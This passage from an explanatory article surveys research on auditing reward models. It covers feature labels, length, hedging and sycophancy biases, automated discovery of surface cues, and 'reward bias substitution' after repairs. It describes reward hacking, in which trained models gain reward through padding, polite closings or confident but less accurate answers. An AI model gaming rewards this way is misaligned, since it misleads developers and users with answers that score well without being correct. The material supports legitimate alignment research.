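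The weights are informative only if the auditor knows what each feature detects. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each feature from texts that activated it. GPT-4o labeled feature 60427, which raises the reward, "ethical considerations". One of the three example texts warns against asking for sensitive information by email, and another proposes a discussion of equality and respect. The third, which only invites further questions and ends with "feel free to ask", has nothing to do with ethics.

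Refusals of harmful requests often end with such an offer, so the feature may at least partly detect this closing formula. This is more plausible because SARM uses only the activations at the last token of an answer. If so, any answer could get extra reward by ending politely. GPT-4o had no good way to detect this, because it was given only texts that activated the feature and no ethical texts that didn't.

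Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could control the reward through a feature. They multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safe answers. The rewards of safe answers to safety-related prompts rose clearly, while those of other texts hardly changed. This shows that the feature is active on safe answers, but a feature for a stock phrase found in most of those answers would produce the same result.

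A label is also a kind of surrogate, a simple description fitted to a limited set of texts, so it needs to be tested with the same intervention. An auditor could add the polite offer to a recipe and remove it from an answer about privacy, then see which change switches the feature on or off.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies sparse autoencoders when the original reward model is unavailable. It trains a new network to pick out one answer written by a language model after preference training from several written by the same model before it. If preference training scaled each answer's probability in proportion to exp(R/β), the formula that Lamparth and colleagues also use, the new network's scores should approximate the reward R. A sparse autoencoder then splits the score into features.

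They tested the reconstruction on five known reward models. It agreed with them on 84% to 88% of pairs, and language models trained on it were hard to distinguish from those trained on the originals. Its scores correlated with the original scores at 0.86 to 0.91, or an R-squared of 0.74 to 0.83. The reconstruction is therefore already a surrogate with a sizeable residual, and the features describe it rather than the original reward models.

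To find features that contribute to reward hacking, Beigi and colleagues flag those whose average contribution on known hacked answers is more than two standard deviations above their usual contribution. In a setting with a length bias, they flagged 22 features, and GPT-4o's labels for these fell into four groups: verbose elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and list-like padding. The flagged features' total contribution was higher for a hacked answer than for an ordinary one 88% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple length check.

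However, GPT-4o wrote these labels from passages in the hacked answers, which were already known to be padded. It would probably have given almost any feature active in those passages a label about padding. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 known examples of hacking, so it is better at explaining a known problem than at finding a new one.

### Biases in strong reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models without a surrogate, by comparing their scores for texts that differed in a controlled way. Four were at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time: three from the Skywork family and one from the research institute AllenAI. The fifth was an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa. All five were biased, but not always in the same direction.

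The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184 and a padded correct one of about 477. A model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was unpadded, but strongly favoured it when it was padded. Several newer models showed the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

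Simple correlations can misrepresent such a bias. The Llama-based Skywork model was one of those that overcorrected, yet its reward correlated with length at +0.27 across the varied answers in RewardBench 2. Longer answers are often better, so the sign of the correlation in ordinary data does not show whether a model rewards or penalizes padding.

The models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with one, their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. Between two wrong answers, all five models preferred the one without hedging. In another test, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each correct answer and recorded which version scored best. The correlation between the best-scoring confidence level and whether the model could identify the correct answer ranged from almost zero to 0.35.

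The sycophancy test used only questions that a model had answered correctly by giving the right option the highest score. The test then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. The table shows how often the model gave the suggested answer the highest score. The last column is about writing style.

| Reward model | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion | Average correlation with a language model's style |
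|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | 0.10 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 0.12 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 0.09 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 0.08 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 0.11 |

Even the best model followed almost a quarter of the wrong suggestions, which should have had no effect. The DeBERTa result is harder to interpret because that model had picked the right option for every one of these questions, but picked it only 60% of the time after a user suggested it. The added sentence seems to have changed its scores in ways that agreement with the user does not explain.

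Few auditors would think to list the style bias. For 4,800 answers, Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each text was under one language model than under nine others, and compared this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size across the ten language models, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4. A reward model can therefore favour text that sounds like a particular language model, and a surrogate with features for length and politeness would not show why.

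The order of answer options in multiple-choice and free-form questions affected every model, with deviations of 2% to 28% between positions. The DeBERTa model strongly favoured the last option.

Fein and colleagues reduced the biases for length, hedging and order by removing a single direction from the models' internal activations. For sycophancy, this either also reduced agreement with correct users or had other drawbacks. Most of their tests use questions with verifiable answers, so the size of these biases in open-ended conversation is less certain.

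### Finding cues that nobody listed

Language models can also propose cues. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) show a language model a batch of texts without their labels and ask for surface patterns that recur but should not matter for the task. The model must write each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a test for more than five bullet points. They then run the code on the whole dataset and keep a pattern if it is clearly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. Because code computes these patterns exactly, an auditor can add them to a surrogate's feature list without any rating error.

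A pattern can be strongly associated with a label without the model using it. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They had a language model rewrite texts to remove the pattern, used code to confirm that it was gone, and had a second language model check that the meaning was the same. Of ten surviving patterns, the classifier BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. Neither used the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", although the odds of a contradiction were about ten times higher when it was present.

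On RewardBench 2, they ran only the search and did not test a reward model. In the safety subset, an apologetic refusal predicted the preference label every time it appeared. Headings helped predict the label in the factuality subset, as did a teacherly opening sentence in the mathematics subset. A reward model could get many comparisons right by relying on surface features of the text, so a good score on this benchmark is limited evidence that it judges the content.

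In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived. Ravuru and Srivastava say that this result does not show whether the subset has no surface cues or has cues that their patterns cannot express. The second possibility is plausible, since a list of six points may be right for one prompt and wrong for the next. The patterns also cannot describe topic or style.

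*RewardExplainer* starts from the reward model instead of the data. A language model reads two answers with different rewards and proposes a property that caused the difference. The method tests whether adding the property to the lower-scoring answer raises its reward and whether removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowers its reward. It then trains the language model to prefer proposals that pass both tests. For the reward model FsfairX, adding the property changed the reward as predicted for 65% of explanations, and removing it did so for 59%. Some explanations may have passed both tests by chance, because random changes in reward would do so about a quarter of the time. An auditor should therefore repeat the edits on many answers.

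From 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, the method produced six suspected biases:

- padding
- polished or technical wording
- repeating the user's details
- mentioning extra applications
- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

An example of the last is adding "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a forecast with no basis for the figure. Fein and colleagues found that vague hedging lowered rewards, so a single yes-or-no feature for "expresses uncertainty" might combine opposite effects and receive a weight near zero. Listing vague hedging and unsupported confidence figures as separate features would be safer.

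Edits to text often change more than the property under test. To limit this, *RewardExplainer* first locates the words that show the property and edits only those. Language models that graded the edits gave them more than 9 out of 10 on average, but some of the published edits also made the answer more accurate. In one example, the edit was meant to add the source of the information to the answer "FM system", and the reward rose by 1.2. The edit also changed "system" to "systems", which is the correct answer to the question. In another, the answer to a question about why cattle can fly wrongly said that they have wings. The edit was meant to put a direct answer first, and the reward rose by 2.7, but the added statement that cattle cannot fly also corrected part of the answer's confusion.

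These are fat-hand edits in text, so an auditor needs the same checks and placebo edits as for a game screen. *RewardExplainer* also describes earlier work by David Reber and colleagues that corrects for imperfect edits by rewriting each answer twice. An auditor can remove a property, restore it, and compare the two rewrites. Changes that the rewriting model makes every time then largely cancel out.

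### Auditing again after a repair

Developers will usually want to remove a bias once an auditor has confirmed it. *RewardExplainer* added the suspected cues to rejected answers and retrained three reward models on the results. RM-Mistral-7B's score on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7, but training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2. On a second benchmark of biases, the targeted data accounted for most of the gain. The Skywork model's score on sycophancy fell from 79.5 to 77.1. A drop this small could be chance, but it is a reason to measure more than the repaired bias.

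Corrections for length alone show a clearer trade-off. Shinoda and colleagues corrected FsfairX by estimating the effect of length and subtracting it. Accuracy rose from 50% to 80% on comparisons where the better answer was plainly formatted and the worse one was stylish, but fell from 88% to 60% where the better answer was the more stylish one. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%, so neither change was visible in the average.

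Removing one bias can make a trained model exploit another, a more harmful outcome that Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. In the experiment where shorter answers became more confident and less accurate, they trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on the rewards of the Skywork Llama model, minus a penalty proportional to the number of tokens in each answer. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty caused the shift. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not fall even with the penalty, so a developer who tested only those would have noticed nothing wrong.

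As a simplified example, suppose a model can give three kinds of answer, all equally common before training, and the developer subtracts 1 point from the reward per 100 tokens. The exponential formula with β = 0.5 gives each kind's share after training.

| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Reward with penalty | Share after training | Share after training with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and careful | 300 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 93.6% | 21.2% |
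| Short and hedged | 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.7% | 21.2% |
| Short and confident | 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.7% | 57.6% |

The confident answer scores 0.5 more than the hedged one with or without the penalty. This difference had little effect while long answers scored far higher than both. Once the penalty removed the long answers' advantage, the difference determined which answer was most common. The Skywork Llama model does score confident answers higher than hedged ones, according to tests by Fein and colleagues.

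Repeating the original audit would miss this. A common type of repair fits a linear surrogate and subtracts its length term from the reward. If the auditor refits the same surrogate to the same data, the weight on length is zero and the other weights are unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues prove this in general, so the repaired model passes by construction. They also examined 30 published works on repairing biases and found none that reported enough evidence to show that the bias was gone and no other had replaced it.

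The new audit therefore needs new data and a longer list of features. The data can come from the optimisation test with two starting policies. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the answers before and after the repair. Format and resemblance to particular language models are also worth measuring, because both are known biases. The auditor adds to the list any feature that has shifted, and refits the surrogate to the new answers.
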